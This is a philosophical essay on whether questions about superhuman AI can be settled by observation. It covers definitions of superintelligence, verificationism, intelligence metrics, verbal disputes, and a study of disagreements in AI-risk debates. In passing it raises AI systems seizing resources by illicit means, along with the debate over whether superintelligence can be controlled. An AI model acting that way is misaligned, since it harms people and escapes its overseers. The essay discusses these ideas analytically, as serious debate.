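# Can Questions About Superhuman AI Be Settled by Observation?

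## The claim and the terms needed to examine it

Superhuman artificial intelligence is AI that does better than the best humans at a stated task or range of tasks. Hardly anyone disputes that superhuman chess programs already exist. But people disagree about whether AI as a whole is, or one day will be, greater than human beings, and some of them come to think that evidence will never settle the question.

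In conversation, people tend to reduce several different objections to the single claim that questions about superhuman AI cannot be settled empirically. According to Western University's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?*, most philosophers think that observable behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Other critics say that predictions about superintelligent machines are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against them.

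A question is empirical if some possible observation would make an answer to it more or less likely. The observation doesn't have to prove the answer, and nobody has to have made it yet. The claim that observation can't settle questions about superhuman AI has two readings. On the strong reading, no possible observation would change the odds on any of these questions, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. On the weaker reading, observations may change the odds but never enough to end the argument. The weaker reading is more plausible, and the only way to check it is to take the questions one at a time and see what prevents an answer.

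### Four obstacles

"This program beats every human at chess" is a simple example of a claim that observation can settle. The rules of chess define "beats", and nobody has to decide whether winning at chess is a good thing. A match could start today, and spectators could see who wins without understanding the program's moves.

Even here the test differs slightly from the claim, since nobody will arrange a match with every person alive. Testers would use an operational definition, which states what procedure and result would count as the thing defined. One such definition might be that the program scores more than half the points in a hundred-game match against each of the ten highest-rated players. Those ten players are a proxy for the human race. A proxy is something observable that people measure in place of what they want to know. This one is good because a program that beats the ten strongest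 players will very probably beat everyone else.

The claim "Chess programs are intelligent" meets the obstacle of words, because people can agree on how the programs play and still disagree about whether they are intelligent. Feser (2026), a philosopher, objects to writers who call what calculators and chess programs do "intelligence", because many critics of AI regard it as mere mimicry. He argues that a good definition would give an independent way of telling who is right. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, avoids this problem by applying the word to capabilities rather than the internal processes that produce them. A follower of Feser and a follower of Yudkowsky could watch the same thousand games and disagree as much as before. Feser would not accept that this dispute is only about a label,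 since he thinks there is a real difference between intelligence and its imitation. But until the two sides agree on what that difference would look like, watching more games won't help them settle it.

The meanings of words also change over time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a suggestion from the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, and maybe superhuman, if they could have seen them. If he is right, someone who said in 1995 that machines would never be humanlike, and who says in the 2020s that they still aren't, may have changed the standard without noticing.

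"A machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task is worth more than a person" poses a different problem. It is an evaluative claim, meaning a claim that something is better, greater or worth more, as opposed to a claim about what it does. Two people could agree on what every word in it means and on the machine's score in every test, but disagree about whether worth depends on ability. A new test result wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they would both accept the result.

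The claim "The first superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth" is clear enough, apart from the word "superintelligence", and makes no value judgment. The result would be easy to judge, but we can't observe it. No superintelligence exists, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to confirm it. Most cases of this kind are less extreme. The only obstacle to settling "Someone will build a superintelligence before 2100" today is that it is too early.

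The last obstacle is the lack of a competent judge. An example is the claim "This system's new proof is correct, though no mathematician alive can follow it." The proof exists, "correct" has an agreed meaning in mathematics, and anybody can read the proof in full, but reading it doesn't tell them whether it is right. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules determine the winner, however baffling the moves were. Many tasks that people care about have no such rule, and the better a system gets at them, the fewer people can grade it.

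A sentence such as "AI will be greater than human beings" faces all four obstacles. "Greater" might mean better at tests, wiser, or more valuable; calling something more valuable is an evaluation; the sentence is about the future; and it is unclear who would be qualified to judge. Each obstacle needs a different response. People can remove the first by agreeing on what "greater" means, but not by collecting more data. An argument about ethics may move people on the second. For the third, they can wait or look for indirect evidence. For the fourth, they need a way to check a result that doesn't require the checker to be as good as the system. The blanket claim goes wrong because showing that one question about superhuman AI faces one of these obstacles does not show that other questions do.

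### Superhuman and superintelligent

A claim that an AI is superhuman needs to specify the task, because otherwise people may disagree only about what the word means. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that far surpass humans in restricted applications and fall far below them elsewhere. If someone calls a savant system superhuman without saying at what, others can object by pointing to all the things it can't do.

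The wide case is called "superintelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its standard meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect "that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect to be far ahead of the cleverest people in nearly all fields, and counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. It left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious.

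*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from the research project AI Impacts, defines superhuman AI as a set of AI systems that together reach human-level performance across virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. The term sounds like a synonym for Bostrom's "superintelligence" but has a different meaning. Suppose a firm owns ten thousand separate programs. One drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer, another reads X-rays as well as a good radiologist, and so on through nearly every job, each costing no more than the person it replaces. A few of the programs, such as those for chess and arithmetic, are far better than any human. The firm owns superhuman AI by AI Impacts' definition but not a superintelligence by Bostrom's, because in most domains its programs match people rather than greatly exceed them.

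The firm of ten thousand programs doesn't qualify as a superintelligence because it only narrowly outperforms humans, not because it has many parts. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because neither is "an intellect", and remarked that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But his 2014 book also describes a "collective superintelligence", which *Collective superintelligence* summarises as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

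A system can also meet Bostrom's definition but not AI Impacts'. A machine that outthinks the best people in every field but costs ten billion dollars an hour to run is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which doesn't mention cost. AI Impacts, however, equates the human-level part of its definition with "high-level machine intelligence", which *Human-Level AI* (2014) defines in the wording AI Impacts used for its expert surveys of 2016 and 2022: unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The machine fails on price. This example is less secure than the first, because the same page also offers a looser definition that the machine would meet, on which a superhuman system is one meaningfully more capable than a human-level system. AI Impacts recognises that both ways of treating cost are useful. Price matters for predicting when AI will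 replace workers, but much less for judging whether an AI could seize resources by illicit means.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "superintelligence" for capability beyond that of large groups of top human experts combined, a much higher bar than beating the best individual in each field. The related term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, but METR's *AGI* notes that definitions vary across sources. Two people whose predicted dates for "superhuman AI" are thirty years apart may therefore be using different definitions and have no disagreement about the future.

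None of these definitions is operational. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, points out that Bostrom concedes his preliminary definition is vague. It doesn't specify what counts as "greatly" or "virtually all", or who chooses the domains of interest. AI Impacts finds a similar problem with "human-level". It imagines AI replacing every hairdresser and giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. If that isn't human-level hairdressing, machines could replace everyone without ever reaching human level. If it is, one might call a machine human-level when buyers will pay as much for it as for a person. But firms already pay more for some machines than they pay a worker, and by that measure, AI Impacts observes, a microscope might be superhuman. Price is therefore an unreliable proxy for ability. Human examinations are proxies too. As Western University notes, people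 designed them for test-takers already assumed to be intelligent, and a pass may not provide the same information about a machine.

### Why "untestable" does not mean "meaningless"

Someone who finds that no observation bears on a sentence may conclude that it has no factual meaning. The logical positivists, a movement that began among philosophers and scientists in Vienna in the 1920s, made this inference a rule, the verification principle. In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, which first appeared in 1936 and introduced the doctrine to English readers, Ayer (1952) held that a sentence is factually significant to a person only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false. He exempted tautologies. Any other sentence that failed the test was a pseudo-proposition, which might stir the emotions but stated no fact. His example, from the metaphysician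 F. H. Bradley, was the claim that the Absolute enters into evolution and progress but is itself incapable of them. Ayer could not conceive of an observation that would help to decide whether this was true.

The principle allowed more untested claims than its reputation suggests. Ayer distinguished what people can verify in practice from what they could verify in principle. His example was the sentence that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could take him there to look, but he knew what he would look for, so the sentence was significant. (A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959.) He also didn't require certainty. No finite number of observations can establish that arsenic is always poisonous, so he accepted a weak sense of "verifiable" in which experience need only make a proposition probable. By these standards, "The first superintelligence would kill everyone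 on Earth" is a factual sentence, because we know what observing it would involve.

The principle was more restrictive for questions of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, the Circle accepted that a conditional norm, which tells people what to do given some aim, could be based on facts about means and ends. But it held that unconditional norms could not be proved empirically, and it rejected the knowledge claims of normative ethics. On that view, the sentence about the machine's worth would be neither true nor false.

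Philosophers gave up the principle mainly because nobody could state it in a way that admitted science and excluded metaphysics. Versions that required conclusive verification excluded the laws of nature, which cover infinitely many cases, while the relaxed versions admitted every sentence. One of Ayer's formulations counted a sentence as factual if, together with some other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises did not entail by themselves. Bradley's sentence that the Absolute enters into evolution passes this test if we add the premise "If the Absolute enters into evolution, this litmus paper is red." The two together entail that the paper is red, and the added premise alone does not. Any other sentence can pass in the same way. Ayer restricted which premises were allowed, but critics then constructed compound sentences that met the new rule and still contained nonsense.

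Carl Hempel, who belonged to the same movement, restated the criterion in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*. Any sentence that is neither analytic nor self-contradictory must be testable by experience, at least in principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1950 he thought it "useless" to keep trying to define testability through deductive links between sentences and observation reports. A year later he concluded that empirical significance belongs to whole theories rather than single sentences, and that it comes in degrees.

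A second complaint was that the verification principle is meaningless by its own standard, because it is neither a tautology nor something an observation could confirm. Its defenders replied that they had only ever offered it as a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", not as a fact. That reply avoids the contradiction, but it also leaves everyone else free to reject the proposal.

The positivists were partly right, though. When opponents insisted that their untestable statements had some other kind of meaning, members of the Circle asked what that meaning was, and by the encyclopedia's account they typically got no convincing answer. Asking how anyone's experience would differ if a claim were true is still a good way to find out what the claim is. But a poor answer shows only that the speaker has been unclear or that evidence will be hard to find, and the sentence may still have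 content.

The fact that a claim can't be tested doesn't show that it is false. If no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial either, so if untestability were a sign of falsehood, both would have to be false, which is impossible. A critic who says that nobody can test whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity has, at most, described the state of the evidence, and that description applies equally to the claim that it wouldn't.

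## Separating disputes about words from disputes about facts

Even if everyone agreed that intelligence means ability, regardless of what goes on inside the machine, "smarter than humans" might still not refer to any single ability. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made this argument in 2017 on his blog, The Technium.

### Intelligence as many abilities

Kelly believes that intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of cognition, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each of which comes in degrees. He thinks most technical people instead picture it as a single quantity, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and a future AI beyond the top of the scale. If they were right, he argues, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody has a measurement that would do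 it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Calculators are similarly uneven. He expects future AIs to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman, meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above it.

Two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether an AI is more capable than a human if they weight the abilities differently. Suppose testers score an AI and a human from 0 to 100 on calculation, planning and social judgement. The AI gets 95, 20 and 40, and the human gets 70, 80 and 85. Someone who cares mostly about calculation might weight the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which puts the AI ahead by 82 to 72.5. Equal weights put the human ahead by 78.3 to 51.7. If planning and social judgement split the remaining weight equally, the AI leads whenever calculation gets more than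 about 68% of the weight. The choice of weights often rests on a judgement about which abilities matter most, and test scores can't provide that judgement.

The overall result also depends on the marking scale. A tester might decide that the calculation test scores the best performers too close together, and re-mark it so that 70 stays at 70 but 95 becomes 200. The two contestants still rank in the same order on that test, but with equal weights the AI now wins overall by 86.7 to 78.3.

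These problems don't arise if one side is better at everything. Suppose a later AI scores 95, 85 and 90 against the same human. It leads by 25 points on calculation and by 5 on each of the other tests, so any set of weights puts it ahead by at least 5. Re-marking the tests could change the size of the lead, but it couldn't reverse the order as long as better performances still got higher marks. Mathematicians call this dominance, and it gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs have a definite order and others don't. People who disagree about the weights can still agree that the later AI is smarter than this human on these three tests.

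Kelly goes too far when he concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If intelligence has many dimensions, some pairs of minds may have no definite order, but it doesn't follow that every pair lacks one. The dimensions may also be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across most mental tests. This is why a single number can summarise a person's scores and still preserve some useful information. The pattern was found in people and doesn't hold for calculators, but testers can find out whether it holds for AI systems by computing the correlations between their scores on different tests.

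Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything we do better than we do. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no one machine beats an average person at everything he or she does physically. Kelly's explanation is an engineering rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a "do everything" mind will lose to specialised ones. The rule may well be true, but it concerns how generalists compare with specialists, and humans are generalists too. A machine could be worse than the best specialised program in every field and still be better than people in all of them. Kelly's prediction is about what machines will do, so a system that beat people at every task on a long list would count heavily against it. The prediction also only makes sense if we can compare people and machines one task at a time.

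### A formula for universal intelligence

A formula that produced its own weights would remove the need for anyone to choose them. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into mathematics:

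Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market, that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each kept between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it on a fixed reference machine. Each environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit of complexity. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

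Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. We could accept approximations, but a worse problem is that a program's length depends on its language, which the reference machine determines here.

A toy case with two environments shows how the choice of reference machine can change which agent scores higher. Agent A can expect rewards of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent B can expect 0.2 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, so the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A scores about 0.116 and B scores 0.05. On another machine, the programs are 6 and 3 bits long, and the same agents, with the same expected rewards, score about 0.027 and 0.103.

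By a known theorem, switching from one reference machine to another changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits. But that number can be large, and a change of only ten bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed that for any agent a computer could run, even one that repeats the same action for ever, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the highest any agent could get. An agent that is optimal by the standard of one machine can also score near the bottom by the standard of another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is subjective.

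They also proved that dominance never occurs across the whole of E. If two agents ever behave differently in the same situation, some environment rewards what one of them did and punishes what the other did. For example, we can construct a world that rewards only agents that walk into walls. This is a good mathematical version of Kelly's point, because it means that no mind is better than another at everything a computer could simulate. But people who worry about superhuman AI almost always have a narrower range of tasks in mind, and dominance is possible within that range once they have written it down.

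There is no agreed account of which reference machines are "natural." Someone might defend the formula by ruling out contrived machines, which is a reasonable thing to want, but people would still have to choose which machines to allow.

### What is supposed to grow

Dominance can show that one system is ahead of another, but not how fast a system is improving. The singularity hypothesis is a claim about the speed of improvement. It holds that AI systems will learn to improve their own intelligence, that each improvement will speed up the next, and that the systems will soon far surpass humans. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) follows an earlier collection of essays in requiring any such hypothesis to specify a quantity whose growth is predicted to accelerate and lead to a break in human history.

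The statistician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea in the 1960s, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because the machine must be better at every activity, his definition doesn't require weighting one activity against another. Thorstad notes that two later writers set their minimum target at a general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, which is 100 to 1,000 times as much. "100 times" only has a meaning on a scale where going from 1 to 2 is the same proportional growth as going from 2 to 4, and an ordering alone doesn't provide such a scale.

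Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea, since many AI researchers use it happily. But he asks for clarification when the claimed increases in intelligence are extreme. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who believes this, he argues, has to explain what "intelligence" means here and show that intelligence in this sense has the properties the hypothesis requires, for example that a given increase in it brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

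Thorstad thinks the better-supported view is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains on measures such as Elo ratings in chess and Go. But this conclusion depends on which quantity is measured. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about ten each decade. Both descriptions fit the same game results. Thorstad invites defenders of the singularity hypothesis to offer alternative metrics that show exponential growth, and odds of winning would be one. They would still have to explain how better odds of winning at chess relate to building better machines.

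### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers described a general test for whether a dispute is verbal. Both sides stop using the suspect word and look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word, and if they can't, it was probably verbal.

One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Without the phrase "go round", the two sides can only say that the man was north, then east, south and west of the squirrel, and that he was never behind its back. They agree on all of that, so they have nothing left to argue about.

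Suppose Anna says that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2040 and Ben says that nobody will. Asked to restate her claim without the word "superintelligence", Anna says she expects a single system to outdo the best human specialist in each of fifty fields, which she lists. Ben expects that too. He had been using the stricter definition from *Keep the Future Human*, which requires a system to outdo large groups of top experts combined. Anna also doubts that this will happen by 2040, so they disagreed only about what the word means. But Ben might instead say that no single system will lead in all fifty fields, because a design that is good for one will be bad for another. They would then disagree about engineering, and they could check their predictions against the list of fields.

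The word "AGI" is even more likely to cause this kind of trouble, since people use it both for systems that exist and for systems that don't. Anna might say that AGI is already here because one program can discuss any academic subject. Ben might say it isn't, because no program can do an office worker's whole job for a year without help. Each could accept the other's description of what programs can do. Chalmers suggests using subscripts in such cases, so Anna could say "AGI₁" and Ben "AGI₂". People who write forecasting questions do much the same when they replace "AGI" with a page of conditions.

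Verbal disputes can have real consequences, as Chalmers acknowledges. If a contract between two companies expires when one of them achieves AGI, a lot of money may depend on the definition. A court would look into what the companies meant when they signed, which it couldn't learn from further tests of the program.

The test also has a limit, because people can run out of other words. If we ban "intelligence", Feser might say that chess programs only mimic understanding, and if we ban that word too, that they don't grasp concepts. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be too basic to restate in simpler terms, and failing to restate a dispute about one of these doesn't prove that the dispute was verbal. So the test can't show that Feser is only arguing about a label, but it does show that his dispute is separate from Anna and Ben's. They can compare the system with specialists in fifty fields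 without deciding whether it understands anything.

Some people will refuse to give up the word. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) explains why this can be reasonable. Gallie had in mind concepts such as democracy and art. Calling something a democracy usually praises it, and the achievement being praised has several parts, which people can reasonably rank differently. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and each claims to be the true heir of some admired example. He thought that such disputes were genuine and that both sides could support their positions with respectable arguments, even though no argument would end the dispute.

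"Intelligence" fits this description fairly well, with human beings as the admired example. "Superintelligence" fits it less well, because Bostrom stipulated its meaning, and someone who dislikes that meaning can coin another term. Gallie's account would explain why the argument over whether machines deserve to be called intelligent never seems to end. But it gives no reason to think that we can't find out what machines can do. Election officials can count votes even though people have argued about the meaning of "democracy" for centuries.

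### What divides the sides in debates about AI risk

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to measure how much of the debate about the risks of AI is about words rather than facts. They used transcripts of 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours and whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

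The researchers had language models break each guest's argument into five types of premise: factual (how things are or were), forecast (what will happen), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what a word covers), and evaluative, or moral (what is good or bad). In the first version, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and produced a final one. The models also added unstated premises that the argument needed.

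They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. This gave 1,118 pairs in the first version, and the models found a disagreement in 1,072 of them. For each disagreement they looked for the root, the earliest conflict that didn't depend on another. The revised version applied a reworked procedure to more material and covered 7,477 pairs.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements, December 2025 | Share of root disagreements, September 2026 | Share of all premises, September 2026 |
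|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9% | 40.1% | 28.7% |
| Forecast | 26.7% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 18.8% | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 1.2% | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | 17.3% | 4.0% | 5.5% |

(The December figures add up to slightly more than 100% in the original.)

The last column shows what we would expect if root disagreements fell on premises at random. Causal premises and forecasts are at the root far more often than that. When Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disagreements about existential risk in the first version, they found the same opposition in all of them. Optimists tended to see AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists saw it as something that emerges from a process its makers don't fully understand.

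The roots of disagreement vary by subject. In the revised version, about 30% of disagreements over whether AI companions are good for human relationships were rooted in evaluative premises, and another 10% in definitional ones. In disagreements about jobs, the definitional share was only 0.2%.

If these figures are even roughly right, most arguments about existential risk would continue even if people stopped using the disputed words. But the definitional share fell from 17.3% to 4.0% between the two versions, and the evaluative share rose about ninefold. Changes in the material and the procedure may explain these shifts, but the smaller figures then depend heavily on how the researchers set up the sorting. Causal disagreements remained the largest category for existential risk, but forecasts overtook them for jobs.

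The causal share may also be overstated. An earlier study by Koçak and other colleagues found that language models identified the sources of conflicts in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but too often attributed them to differences in causal beliefs. That bias would push the results in the direction that Truong and colleagues report. Two human reviewers checked whether the models had represented the guests faithfully in 200 of the extracted arguments, and passed 196 without reservation. For the sorting of disagreements into types, the revised version instead reports how often the models agreed with one another, which was 84.6% of the time for existential risk once they had matched a conflict. Models that learned from similar text may share the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with a human judge.

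Verbal disputes are especially hard to detect by this method. They usually happen because nobody has defined a word, so the conflicting definitions aren't in the transcript and the model has to guess them. The model has to guess values too. In the first version, guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled in premises such as "Humanity being destroyed is bad". Hardly anyone would reject that, so the guests' values may have looked more alike than they are.

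One of the study's examples shows how a dispute about words could be mistaken for a dispute about facts. The models traced the disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy to two conflicting premises. LeCun's was that people can control the behaviour of AI through design, and Yampolskiy's was that controlling "AGI or superintelligence" is fundamentally impossible. The models labelled this a factual disagreement about how things are, though Yampolskiy's premise is about systems far beyond any that existed when he spoke. More importantly, the two premises have different subjects. They could both be true if LeCun meant the systems that engineers will build over the next few decades and Yampolskiy meant something far more capable. Under Chalmers's test, they would drop the words "AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence" and describe one particular system, including what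 it can do and who is trying to control it. They would very likely still disagree about that system, since LeCun also expects safeguards to improve along with the systems, while Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could be fatal.

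## What observation can contribute to claims about worth

Watching what happens to a powerful AI system might one day show whether LeCun or Yampolskiy was right. It wouldn't settle whether that system is worth more than a human being, which is a question of value. That may also be partly a question of words, because the meaning of "greater" or "worth more" isn't obvious unless someone specifies "at what".

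### Greater what?

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. A red car is a car and is red, and you can check the two facts separately. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. "Big" works differently. If a big flea were simply a flea and big, it would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach thought that "good" is like "big". You can't establish that something is a good car by finding out separately that it is good and that it is a car, because you have to know what it is before you can say whether it is a good one.

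"Greater" seems to need a noun in the same way. We know what to look for if someone claims that a program is a greater chess player than any human, but not if they claim only that it is greater than any human. Even if every chess player is a mind, it doesn't follow that a superhuman chess player is a superhuman mind, just as Geach's big flea isn't a big animal. If the program were also a better lawyer and a better radiologist than any human, it would be superhuman at three jobs, but someone would still have to argue that this made it a greater being.

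Geach thought very general nouns such as "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard for judging something good or bad. He said it was senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, although it was a bad thing to happen to a living organism. "Being" looks just as empty. "Human being" is more specific, but a machine isn't a human being, so it can't be a better one than we are.

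Geach's claim may be too strong. Someone can call a nerve gas an excellent weapon and also say that its existence is bad, and most of us understand the second remark without asking "a bad what?" But a weaker requirement is hard to avoid. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that every comparison of value has to be made in some respect. Mozart can't simply be better than Michelangelo, though he might be more creative. So anyone who thinks AI is worth more than human beings should say in what respect. The answer with the most serious consequences is that the AI has a stronger moral claim, so that if we could help only the AI or a human, we ought to help the AI.

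### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. An article in Boston Review illustrates the difference with a dropped stone that "ought" to land in three seconds. If it doesn't, we have made a bad prediction, but the stone has done nothing wrong.

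On Hume's view, we can't infer whose interests come first from the fact that a system solves more problems than any person. We would also need a premise such as "whoever solves more problems has the stronger claim to help." Few people would accept that premise if it were stated explicitly, since it would also rank human beings by how many problems they solve.

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found an exception to Hume's thesis that an "ought" can't be derived from an "is". From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought", but it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone, because the part about tea already makes it true. Prior showed that Hume's thesis needs more careful wording, but not how to get useful moral advice out of facts.

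Geach bridges the gap by appealing to what people want. Normally, and other things being equal, someone who wants a knife will choose one he thinks good. Geach thought this was part of what wanting and choosing are, not just a habit. This account works well for tools and experts. If tests show that a program diagnoses cancer better than any doctor, a patient who wants a correct diagnosis has a reason to use it. But that reason comes partly from the patient's wish, and no test of the program's skill gives anybody a reason to put the program's interests above the patient's. Geach added that everyone has to choose how to act, so calling an action good or bad should matter to anyone. He admitted that it was much harder to find a purely descriptive meaning for "good human act" than for "good knife", and he didn't supply one.

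Ayer went further than Hume, holding that "stealing is wrong" states no fact at all and only expresses disapproval, as if one had said "stealing" in a tone of horror. When people seem to argue about morality, he thought, they are really arguing about facts, such as what someone intended or what the effects would be. In his view, once they agreed on the facts, they would disagree only if their values differed, and they could then express their feelings but not argue.

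Ayer held that disputes about values are really disputes about facts, and many are. Two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to delete an AI system may find that one of them thinks it can suffer and the other doesn't. But Geach later found a serious problem with Ayer's view that moral sentences express the speaker's approval or disapproval. Someone who says "If it is wrong to delete this system, it is wrong to pay someone else to delete it" hasn't expressed disapproval of deleting anything. Yet if we add "It is wrong to delete this system", it follows that it is wrong to pay someone else to delete it. The argument is valid only if "it is wrong to delete this system" means the same thing in both places, so its meaning can't just be the disapproval a speaker expresses by asserting it. Later philosophers who share Ayer's general outlook have built more elaborate theories to deal with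 this, and whether they succeed is still disputed. Geach's objection shows that we can reason about values and catch one another in inconsistencies, but we may still be unable to learn from observation which values to start from.

### Can we observe that something is wrong?

Scientists test their theories by observation rather than deriving them from it, and perhaps we could test moral principles in the same way. Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that we can't. In his best-known example, someone turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that it is wrong. He compared this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton."

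According to the Pomona College lecture notes on Harman's argument, he thought that all observation depends on theory, and that without a theory the physicist would see only a streak. So he didn't object that the moral observer relies on prior beliefs. The two cases differ in what we need to assume to explain each thought. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes the proton. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need only assume that he believes cruelty to animals is wrong, whether or not that belief is true.

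Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that moral facts do explain things, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022). We say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved, and this sounds like an ordinary explanation. Sturgeon also suggested asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. If the children hadn't been doing anything wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and the passer-by wouldn't have thought it was wrong. So the wrongness seems to make a difference to what the passer-by thinks.

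A defender of Harman will answer that this assumes burning cats is wrong. It does, but Sturgeon could reply that the physicist also assumes a good deal of physics. I think he shows that Harman can't rule out moral explanations merely by pointing to the observer's psychology.

His reply doesn't give us a way to choose between rival moral principles, though. Suppose one person thinks that all suffering matters and another thinks that only human suffering does. They can agree about how much pain the cat is in, what the children will do next and how the passer-by will react. Physicists can often choose between rival theories by finding a case where the theories predict different trails, but these two people may never make different predictions about any cat or computer.

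### Words that describe and judge

Hilary Putnam thought the contrast between facts and values was too sharp. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he pointed to words such as "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was cruel and that his cruelty provoked rebellions is criticising the king as well as describing him and explaining the rebellions.

The usual response is to split a word like "cruel" into a description, such as "causes great suffering", and a separate expression of disapproval. Putnam replied that the description doesn't pick out the right cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but they weren't usually cruel. To know which acts count as cruel, we have to understand what people who use the word care about.

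Putnam is right that evidence can support a value-laden claim. Letters and court records, for example, can show that a king was cruel. But people can refuse to use a word because they reject the values that go with it. An atheist may know which jokes believers would call blasphemous and still not think any joke is blasphemous. And unlike "cruel", "worth more" has too little descriptive content for us to learn how to apply it by looking at agreed cases.

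"Superhuman" may be one of Putnam's mixed words. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor argues that it means "human, but more so". We don't call cheetahs superhuman, although they run faster than any person. Superman can fly, but so can a rocket. In her view, he is superhuman because he also loves, grieves and hopes more intensely than we do. She thinks a machine that finishes tasks quickly but feels nothing is a different kind of thing, and that calling it superhuman devalues what it lacks.

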